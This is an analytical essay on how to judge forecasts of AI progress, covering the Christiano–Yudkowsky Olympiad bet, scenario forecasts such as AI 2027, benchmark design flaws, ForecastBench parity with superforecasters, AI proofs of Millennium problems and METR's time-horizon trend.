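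Even a factor of 2 is too large an update about whose theory of AI is right. One commenter argued for 1.05 instead, because neither man had put much work into the forecast, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. His forecast had doubled within a week without any news about AI. If he had never looked at the old papers and had stayed at 4%, the gold medal would have counted 4 to 1 against him, even though his theory would have been the same.

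In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the bet, Christiano mentions another problem, which he calls adverse selection. Yudkowsky picked the statement of Christiano's that he most disagreed with. An opponent who can choose is likely to pick a mistake, so that mistake is weak evidence about Christiano's other guesses. But Christiano didn't attribute the whole result to adverse selection, and wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

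Christiano had also written down in 2022 how much losing the bet would change his views. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These shifts correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. Few people who bet on AI do this, and it makes it much harder for the loser to dismiss the bet later as unimportant. He also said that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no real trend to extrapolate, so the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is gradual in crowded, well-funded fields.

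### How many bets it would take

Christiano knew that one bet would settle little, and he calculated the effect of eight. If he gave each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12%, he expected the evidence to favor him by a factor of 2 if none happened, and to favor Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.5 if one did. The table shows a check of these figures, assuming that the events are independent.

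| Events that happen, out of 8 | Probability if 4% is right | Probability if 12% is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 for Christiano |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
| Two | 3.5% | 19% | 5.3 for Yudkowsky |

His sum is nearly right. The exact figure for one event is 3 × (0.88/0.96)<sup>7</sup>, or 1.63. He seems to have divided 3 by 2, the factor for all eight bets, when he would have won only seven of them.

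Bets on unlikely events are a slow way to learn who is right. If one forecaster gives each event a 4% chance and the other gives it 12%, it would take roughly 50 to 80 independent bets, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of one of them. If they give 25% and 75%, it would take five or six. A commenter urged Yudkowsky to find something he thought much more likely than not and Christiano didn't. Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to find any event that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%. Christiano would have preferred a bet on which his own probability was closer to 50%.

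### How far ahead a "not yet" can be trusted

During the exchange, Yudkowsky asked how much warning Christiano expected to get before AI won the gold medal. Yudkowsky doubted that people can usually rule things out more than about two years ahead, an ability he called "Nope Vision". He recalled asking a gathering of eminent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one named Winograd schemas, puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. AI solved them at the stated level in the third year.

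He worried that sceptics can be right for years without any foresight. Suppose an event will happen in twenty years, and someone announces every January that it won't happen within four years. That person will be right 16 times out of 20, but wrong in the last four years, the only ones when a warning would have been useful. To show foresight, they would have to change their answer before those four years begin.

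Christiano answered that he had no fixed limit on how far ahead he could forecast. It depended on how long and steady the relevant trend was, and theorem proving hardly had one. That answer is sensible, and it fits the errors that Farmer and Lafond found when they forecast from short records. But it also suggests that 4% was too confident, since predicting that something won't happen within four years needs more support in a field with no trend than in a field with a long one. The medal came three years and eight months after he said it was significantly more than five years away.

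Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has the longest public record of this kind. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He was right to doubt the car makers who were then promising driverless cars for around 2020. But he also predicted that before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

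Brooks also predicted that AI's "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later counted large language models as a success. That grade is generous because those models are deep learning. But he fixed his dates in advance and grades all his predictions together, so anyone can disagree with a particular grade. His yearly tallies need the same caution as the forecasts of the sceptic who says "not within four years" every January. If a prediction of "no earlier than 2030" holds each year until then, those years are not separate successes.

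The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, has made both dated and undated predictions. In March 2024 he predicted seven to ten GPT-4-level models that year, a price war, no massive advance and no reliable fix for hallucinations. Most of this held up well, though o3, which OpenAI announced that December, makes "no massive advance" debatable. His best-known claim, in a 2022 essay, was that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He gave no date or measure for it, so his supporters can still cite any model error as evidence for the claim, and his critics can cite any newer model as evidence against it.

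In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no artificial general intelligence by the end of 2029, and proposed five tests for it, but Musk didn't accept. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten tasks, including understanding a new film, writing long programs without bugs, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. This bet tests Marcus's views much better than the Olympiad bet tested Christiano's, because several of the tasks are the kind that Marcus has long said language models can't do reliably.

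### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

The best-known successful forecast by someone who expected fast progress is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes AI year by year. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise he expected in AI-written propaganda hadn't happened.

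Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was impressive, given that he wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT. Two of the three errors were events that happened sooner than he predicted. But Alexander was helping Kokotajlo with his next scenario when he wrote this assessment, and much of the 2021 post is narrative without probabilities, so a friendly reader has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a match.

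The next scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 with many more numbers in it. Behind the overall figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo gave for 2025, 65% of the predicted pace, the individual results varied a great deal:

| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
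| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They got 65% by averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative. They also admitted an error in a graph of METR's time horizons that they had published with the scenario. Progress in 2025 was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model had implied.

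A harder problem was that the team revised some of its starting points. The scenario includes estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and the team later decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. If, to use invented figures, the team first put the speed-up at 1.3 times but now thinks it began at 1.1 and has since risen to 1.3, then AI has made progress, but a comparison with the original estimate shows none. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders confirmed that this mostly explained the very low score on that measure.

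By August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It had by then dropped some of the older predictions from the calculation. Its largest numerical miss was on how much the public cares about AI, which had not risen in the survey the team used. It also counted the scenario's section on China as a miss, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects.

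AI's acceleration of research was one of the scenario's worst results in August, but the verdict reversed in November. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland's reaction to a METR report which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland wrote that if METR is right, AI's acceleration of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Much of the change came from a better estimate, which shows how uncertain a grade is when nobody can directly measure what was predicted.

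The team's forecasts also moved in both directions. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report from January 2026, says that the team had pushed fully autonomous programming back from 2027 to the early 2030s. Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction, and for a while events seemed to support him. Within months Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports, and by November the whole team thought that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027. Revising in both directions is healthier than the pattern in the AI researchers' survey answers, which had only moved earlier. But it makes it harder to say what the team predicted, because admirers and critics can each cite the month's forecast that suits them.

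*AI 2027* described faster progress than some of its writers expected. When it came out, Lifland, one of those writers, had a median forecast of 2030 for a superhuman programmer. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would be faster than he had forecast, so the same result could count as a miss for *AI 2027* but be surprisingly fast to him.

### Forecasts by company leaders

Company leaders have mostly made the opposite mistake from the tournament forecasters, predicting progress too early. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020, and Musk has since set several later dates. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2025), an unsigned website, marks this prediction as a failure. It reports that Amodei first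 said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic, then said it was true only on many of the company's teams.

Amodei's forecast is hard to judge partly because he didn't specify whose code he meant. He was far off if he meant all the code in the world, but he may have been only somewhat early if he meant code at companies like his own. The second reading would fit Todd's finding that leaders' six-month predictions took between six and 18 months to come true.

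Anthropic also made a more formal forecast in March 2025, when it told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. According to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, no other AI company seems to have published an official date. Redwood tried to make the forecast checkable and explained why it was sceptical. The deadline has not quite passed, and people could disagree about whether AI has met the "most disciplines" standard, since it could exceed leading mathematicians long before it matches leading biologists.

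Leaders of AI companies know about unreleased models, which should make them better forecasters over the next few months. But they also benefit when investors and recruits expect advances to come soon, and they rarely attach probabilities to their predictions. A chief executive who thinks something has a 30% chance of happening within a year can say that it "could" happen, and listeners will remember this as a prediction that it would.

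### Picking the forecaster who was right

After a surprising result, people look for someone who predicted it and ask that person about the future. But some of those who were right will just have been lucky, like people who guess coin flips correctly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people publish scenarios about AI and 10 of them have real insight. Each of those 10 has a 50% chance of writing a scenario that looks accurate five years later, and each of the other 990 has a 2% chance. About 25 scenarios will look accurate, 5 by people with insight and 20 by people who were lucky. A success therefore raises the chance that its writer has insight from 1% to about 20%, which is a large increase, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

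A second forecast is worth much more than further praise for the first. If all 25 try again with the same chances, two or three of the insightful people will succeed, but on average only 0.4 of the lucky ones, so someone who has succeeded twice has an 86% chance of being insightful. *AI 2027* is a second forecast, because Kokotajlo was already known for the 2021 scenario when he wrote it. The accuracy of its predictions for 2025 and 2026 is therefore better evidence about him than the more famous success of the 2021 scenario.

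The calculation assumes that a forecaster who was lucky once is no more likely to be lucky again, which gives AI forecasters too much credit. Someone who always expects fast progress will look good in every fast year, as will everyone else who shares that temperament. The same goes for habitual sceptics when progress is slow. A record is more convincing if the forecaster was sometimes right to expect less progress than their allies did, or did better on the same questions than others with the same general outlook.

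A useful record also has to include every forecast, so that nobody can count the successes and ignore the failures. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 as 33 successes, 13 partial successes and 23 failures. This 48% success rate is hard to interpret without probabilities for the forecasts, because it would be poor for easy predictions and excellent for very hard ones.

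Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives probabilities its author set in January, about 80% for AI managing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about 20% for each of five harder ones. Those probabilities imply about four successes in the first group and one in the second. By mid-August AI had probably managed three of the first group, including the hardest Olympiad problem, and arguably one of the second, a publishable result in mathematics. It was nowhere near organising a wedding, another of the tasks. The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. The count is consistent with that, but ten tasks are too few to show it clearly, and the author did the grading, with help from AI models.

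Outside graders can reduce that last problem. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected artificial general intelligence by 2027. It marks three as on track, one as clearly wrong (the prediction that openly available models would fade) and four as open or too early to judge. The grader also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which few people do when they grade themselves.

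The most informative records would come from people with opposing theories who give very different numerical answers to the same questions. Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil came close to this in November 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will be at least 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favour, and if it doesn't, at least 1.6 in Erdil's. A failure in the Olympiad bet would have given a ratio of only 1.1. Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI can't do those things by the end of 2027, progress will have been slower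 than even Erdil, the more cautious of the two, expected.

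## Tests fixed before the results: benchmarks, open problems and pre-registration

Erdil's forecasts for 2027 name the tasks and the date, but someone will still have to decide afterwards what counts as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Scientists in other fields try to avoid arguments over such decisions through pre-registration, which means publishing a study's questions, measures and planned analysis before they see the data.

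Researchers testing a heart drug might record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and days in hospital. If they choose the main measure after seeing the results, they can pick whichever one happened to improve. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration started to become standard, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Medicine changed in other ways over those years, but Kaplan and Irvin thought that declaring the outcome in advance may have been part of the reason.

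To do the same for a claim about AI progress, someone would have to fix six things beforehand:

- the tasks
- the scoring rule, including what counts as a right answer
- the threshold, meaning the score that would support the claim
- the date by which AI has to reach it
- the tester
- the budget, which covers computing power, number of attempts, tools and human help

Most benchmarks fix only the tasks and the scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) came out at the end of January. In February Google's Gemini 3 scored 48.4%, which Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* called "staggering". Writers could choose either description because nobody had agreed what score would count as failing. The exam's creators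 had written that models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and Gemini 3 fell just short of that. But "plausibly" isn't a probability, so it is hard to say how much the miss should count against them.

Not specifying who runs a test, or on what budget, can matter as much. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes how a reporter gave three AI products 74 English and mathematics questions from South Korea's new university entrance exam in November 2026. A paid version of Claude Opus 5.5, set to high effort, answered all 74 correctly. The free version of Perplexity got 71, and skipped two questions because it couldn't read a chart and a graph in the uploaded files. Free ChatGPT got 60. AI's score on this exam ranged from 81% to 100%, depending on which product the reporter used and how.

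Even in a well-run test, a perfect score measures a system's performance, not how fast AI is improving. To test a claim about speed, someone has to say beforehand what score to expect if progress is fast and what score if it is slow. Full marks on the Korean exam are evidence against a forecast that AI would get 50 questions right in 2026, but not against a forecast of all 74.

### How a fixed test can mislead

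If a benchmark's questions are public, they and their answers may be in a model's training data. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) says that its developers keep a private set of extra questions and periodically check whether models do better on the public ones, which would suggest memorisation. Another remedy is to write new questions, as the Korean exam does every year. Leaked questions are therefore unlikely to explain Claude's full marks there, though years of past papers in the same style may have helped.

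Companies can also train models on tasks that resemble a benchmark, so that scores rise faster than the ability people care about. The research firm SemiAnalysis made a related complaint about GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional work. Each GDPval prompt contains every detail the model needs, while people in real jobs spend much of their time finding those details. SemiAnalysis therefore built GDPx, which puts models in simulated workplaces. One task, about a private equity deal, requires searching some 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work in November 2026, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. But GDPx tasks are also longer and harder, so the low scores don't show how much models depend on having every detail in the prompt. A tester could measure that only by giving models the same tasks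 with and without the details supplied.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. Two models that both score 74 out of 74 may differ a great deal in ability. Developers usually respond by building a harder test, but then nobody can compare new scores with old ones. Metaculus (2026) hopes to avoid saturation in FutureEval, its benchmark of how well AI predicts world events, by making the questions harder over time. This also makes scores hard to compare over time, because a model whose score stays the same while the questions get harder is improving. The scores are meaningful only when compared with those of people who answered the same questions.

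Faulty questions limit the score a model can get. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, a model that solves everything will score about 90%. FrontierMath had this fault until Epoch AI corrected it, and scores from after the correction can't be compared with earlier ones. SemiAnalysis flagged nearly half the tasks in a popular coding benchmark as broken, according to Under30CEO. Longer tasks may not have an agreed answer. On a sample of GDPval tasks, human experts agreed with each other's grading only 71% of the time. SemiAnalysis tried to prevent such faults in GDPx by accepting tasks only from suppliers whose work passed its quality checks the first time.

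People can also choose which benchmark to cite after seeing the scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath's corrected problems in June 2026. A month later, it scored 3.5% on the benchmark in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tests careful looking with tasks such as counting the regions in an image. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems, while three human volunteers averaged 96.1%. A writer could accurately cite either of Fable 5's scores to make it look very capable or very weak. Naming the benchmarks before the scores come in prevents this. Combining many benchmarks into one index also helps, but someone still has to decide which ones to include.

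### Choosing questions because models fail them

On 24 November 2026 Google released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*. The top five answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

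Much of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that makes random mistakes on 3% of questions will get four in a row right 89% of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup>). The stricter score is still useful because a business that wants to automate a routine job needs the model to be right every time. It also separates models that the ordinary score no longer can. The leading models all scored between 98.5% and 100% when they needed only one success in four tries.

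How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions matters more for claims about progress. In May and June 2026 they gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If every model had a 98% chance of answering a question correctly each time, and the mistakes were independent, the question would still pass this filter one time in three. Reviewers then kept only questions on which a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

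So the scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. To estimate that, a tester would have to include all the easy questions that every model got right. The filter also affects which weaknesses stand out. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but that share depends partly on how many visual questions passed the filter.

The filter can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two equally good models each fail 50 of 1,000 easy questions, mostly different ones. If a tester keeps only the 50 that the first model failed, it will score 0% and the second about 95%. Anyone who took the second for a newer version of the first would see an enormous improvement. The effect in Humanity's First Exam should be in the same direction but much smaller, because Kelly and colleagues used five models and then added variants of each question. Google's *We're launching Humanity's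 First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months. Some of that progress may come from comparing models that helped to select the questions with models that didn't.

Google is also asking the public for more everyday questions that models get wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports $50,000 in prizes. If Google keeps adding such questions and dropping the ones that models have mastered, scores could stay flat however much models improve.

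Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem at the other end of the scale. Its creators started with about 70,000 submissions and discarded questions that the leading models of the time could answer. First scores were therefore bound to be low, whatever those models could do, and the later rise looks steeper than it would on questions chosen without regard to models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual test with 2,876 questions, argues for instead establishing that people can solve the questions, independently of how models perform.

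The filter suited Kelly and colleagues, who wanted to find the remaining failures so that developers could fix them. The best models now answer nearly all of these questions correctly on a single try, even though every family began with a question that some model had failed. A reader could reasonably take the benchmark as evidence of high ability or of poor reliability, but couldn't use it to tell how fast either is changing.

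### Questions about future events

Nobody can leak the answer to a question about something that hasn't happened yet. ForecastBench therefore tests AI systems on 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from data series (for example, whether an inflation measure will be higher in a year). The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

ForecastBench also comes closer than most benchmarks to pre-registration, because its organisers attached a forecast to it. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, while the best model scored 0.101 (lower is better). The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and Bastani and colleagues extended that trend to estimate when AI would match superforecasters.

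| Questions | Projected date of parity | 95% range | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| From data series | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| From markets | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 | An AI system ranked above them by July 2026 |
| Both together | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 | Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them by July 2026 |

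The projections were rough, since the date for both kinds together was later than the date for either alone, but they were fairly accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came out in July 2026, four months before the main projected date and well inside the range. AI had advanced at about the pace of the straight-line projection made nine months earlier, or slightly faster.

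Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the LEAP panel's median forecasts, made by February 2026, for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Those forecasts look too late, but they haven't clearly failed, because beating a score is a stricter standard than being statistically indistinguishable from it.

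"Indistinguishable" is a weak claim because it means only that the test did not find a difference, which can also happen when there is too little data to detect one. For the leading system, built by Cassi AI, the test gave a p-value of 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a result at least this unfavourable to Cassi would occur about 41% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

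Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, has a more basic objection. The human scores all date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered one set of questions, largely alone and with little updating. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites research showing that teams of forecasters outperform individuals. The newer AI systems have also never answered the same questions as the superforecasters. The organisers adjust for this by estimating how hard each question was, and they accept that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

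Keeping the superforecaster baseline fixed at its 2024 level helps in measuring how fast AI is improving, because nobody can move it after seeing the results, though its exact level becomes harder to determine as the questions change. The baseline is much weaker support for the claim that AI now equals the best human forecasting, because the superforecasters weren't working the way they normally do.

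Metaculus avoids the problem by having professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports gaps of 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant, so a fresh human baseline leads to nearly the same conclusion as the old one. But this compares a team of ten AI systems with a team of ten people, and four of the professionals individually beat every AI system.

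Metaculus had projected in February that AI would surpass its professionals by mid-2027. That projection came from tests of single models with a standard prompt, so the near-tie between teams doesn't show whether it was right. Nor does AI's victory in the Metaculus Cup, which Hindustan Times reported in September. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, describes such tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. The forecaster doubted a year earlier that AI could compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks it is close.

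### Copied forecasts and forecasters named in advance

The answers to ForecastBench's questions can't leak, but on market questions the prompt for many systems includes the market's own forecast, which is a very good guess. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. They also run a separate leaderboard where models aren't given these forecasts.

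*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tests whether anyone on the main leaderboard adds anything to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Some 90 entries might have been about as accurate as the market, and about two of that many should appear to beat it by luck. Before the correction, two clearly did, Cassi's system and the median superforecaster.

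Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve more credit than a lucky pair, because other people had singled them out weeks before the analysis. This is the reasoning behind pre-registration, and it holds for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is much weaker for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out in July because it already topped the leaderboard. Dominus then tested the system on many of the same results, whereas a pre-registered hypothesis has to come before the data. A fair test would use only questions that Cassi's system answered after July.

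The organisers planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their answers and people with real decisions to make choose the questions.

### Open mathematical problems

Developers can't accidentally train a model on the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for each. AI solved two of them in the autumn of 2026.

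The first was the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, which OpenAI's technology solved in September. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude in about six weeks. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified it the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent programs and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also confirmed it.

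Few people expected this. AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median date of 2054 for a result of this kind. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was an exception. He predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

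By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, but the two Millennium problems are in some ways better evidence. Thousands of mathematical problems are open, some because they are very hard and others because hardly anyone has tried them. When a company announces a collection of successes, readers don't know how many other problems its models tried and failed to solve, so the collection has the same weakness as the 20-test example, but with an unknown number of tests. Somebody also has to judge afterwards how important the solved problems were.

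The Clay institute chose its problems long before anyone could have tailored the list to what AI does well. Anyone can see which ones AI has not solved, and sceptics can't easily claim now that the Riemann hypothesis was never very important. Past progress on the list also gives a baseline. In the 26 years before 2026, mathematicians solved one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture. If solutions had kept arriving at that average rate, the chance of two or more in a single year would have been about 1 in 1,400. One success is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even at three times that rate the chance would be only about 1 in 160.

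The collection is still strong evidence that something changed. Seven months earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of FrontierMath's open problems, and selective reporting alone could hardly explain hundreds of successes. But we can't calculate a success rate from the collection, so it is a poor guide to whether AI will solve the next problem someone names.

But the institute drew up the Millennium list to encourage mathematicians, not to test AI, so it has no deadline and no limit on computing power or human help. Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, and says Claude often outpaced him later. A sceptic could credit the proof to a mathematician with a powerful tool. A test designed for AI would state in advance how much steering it allows.

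Even what counts as a solution is disputed. The Clay Institute's prize requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who expects to be satisfied by a proof that passes the computer check but says he doesn't understand it yet. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute's rules require mathematicians to understand the proof, as well as a computer to check it. The forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance in 2026 were therefore badly surprised if a computer-checked proof counts as a solution. If their question had required the institute's recognition, it would have resolved as "no", because the two-year wait runs until at least late 2028.

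## Trend lines and claims that progress has sped up

A single result can't show whether AI is improving faster than it used to. That requires a measure that works for both weak old models and strong new ones, and models reach top scores on most benchmarks too quickly to provide one. METR therefore measures tasks by how long they take humans, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and AI companies track how well their models predict text. People have used each of these measures to argue that progress has sped up.

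### How METR computes a time horizon

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart of time horizons as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. To make the chart, METR first timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take between a few seconds and eight hours. It paid them extra for speed or success. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average.

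METR combined three sets of tasks because no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easiest set as 66 fragments of programming work that take 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest as research problems on which most experts can make progress given eight hours.

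METR then ran each AI model on the same tasks and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *β* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

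In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a METR researcher explains what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. The figure refers to how long a task takes people, and the model may finish such a task in minutes. It also doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything that people do in five hours, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. According to Second Thoughts, many readers missed this and took METR's first study as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years, when it was if anything evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

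### The 2025 trend as a forecast

In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. It had not yet seen later models, so the trend line works as a forecast for them. METR also noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it based this on only six recent models.

CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that the next models, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, each reached its task length one to three months before the seven-month line predicted. The gap then widened. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a task length of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and the later figures in the table. The last two columns show forecasts that start from o1 and assume a fixed doubling time.

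| Model | Released | Measured horizon | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Forecast, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours | 2.2 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.7 hours | 7.5 hours |

The four-month forecasts did much better, so METR's tentative remark about recent models was a better guide than its headline figure. METR doesn't deserve full credit for that, because it raised "three to five months" as a possibility rather than forecasting it.

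The table somewhat exaggerates the miss. CivAI's smaller gaps suggest that o1 was a little below METR's fitted line, which makes it a low starting point. METR (2026) also changed the test, enlarging it to 228 tasks and removing some faulty ones, and the new version gives a faster trend. METR acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. As with FrontierMath, part of the difference between forecast and result comes from measuring the result differently.

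### An interval of 5 to 66 hours

The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 13.2 times the lower bound, a difference of 3.7 doublings. That is 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months, or 26 months at one every seven.

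The interval is so wide because METR can only locate a model's limit with tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR says it has timed people on just 5 of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

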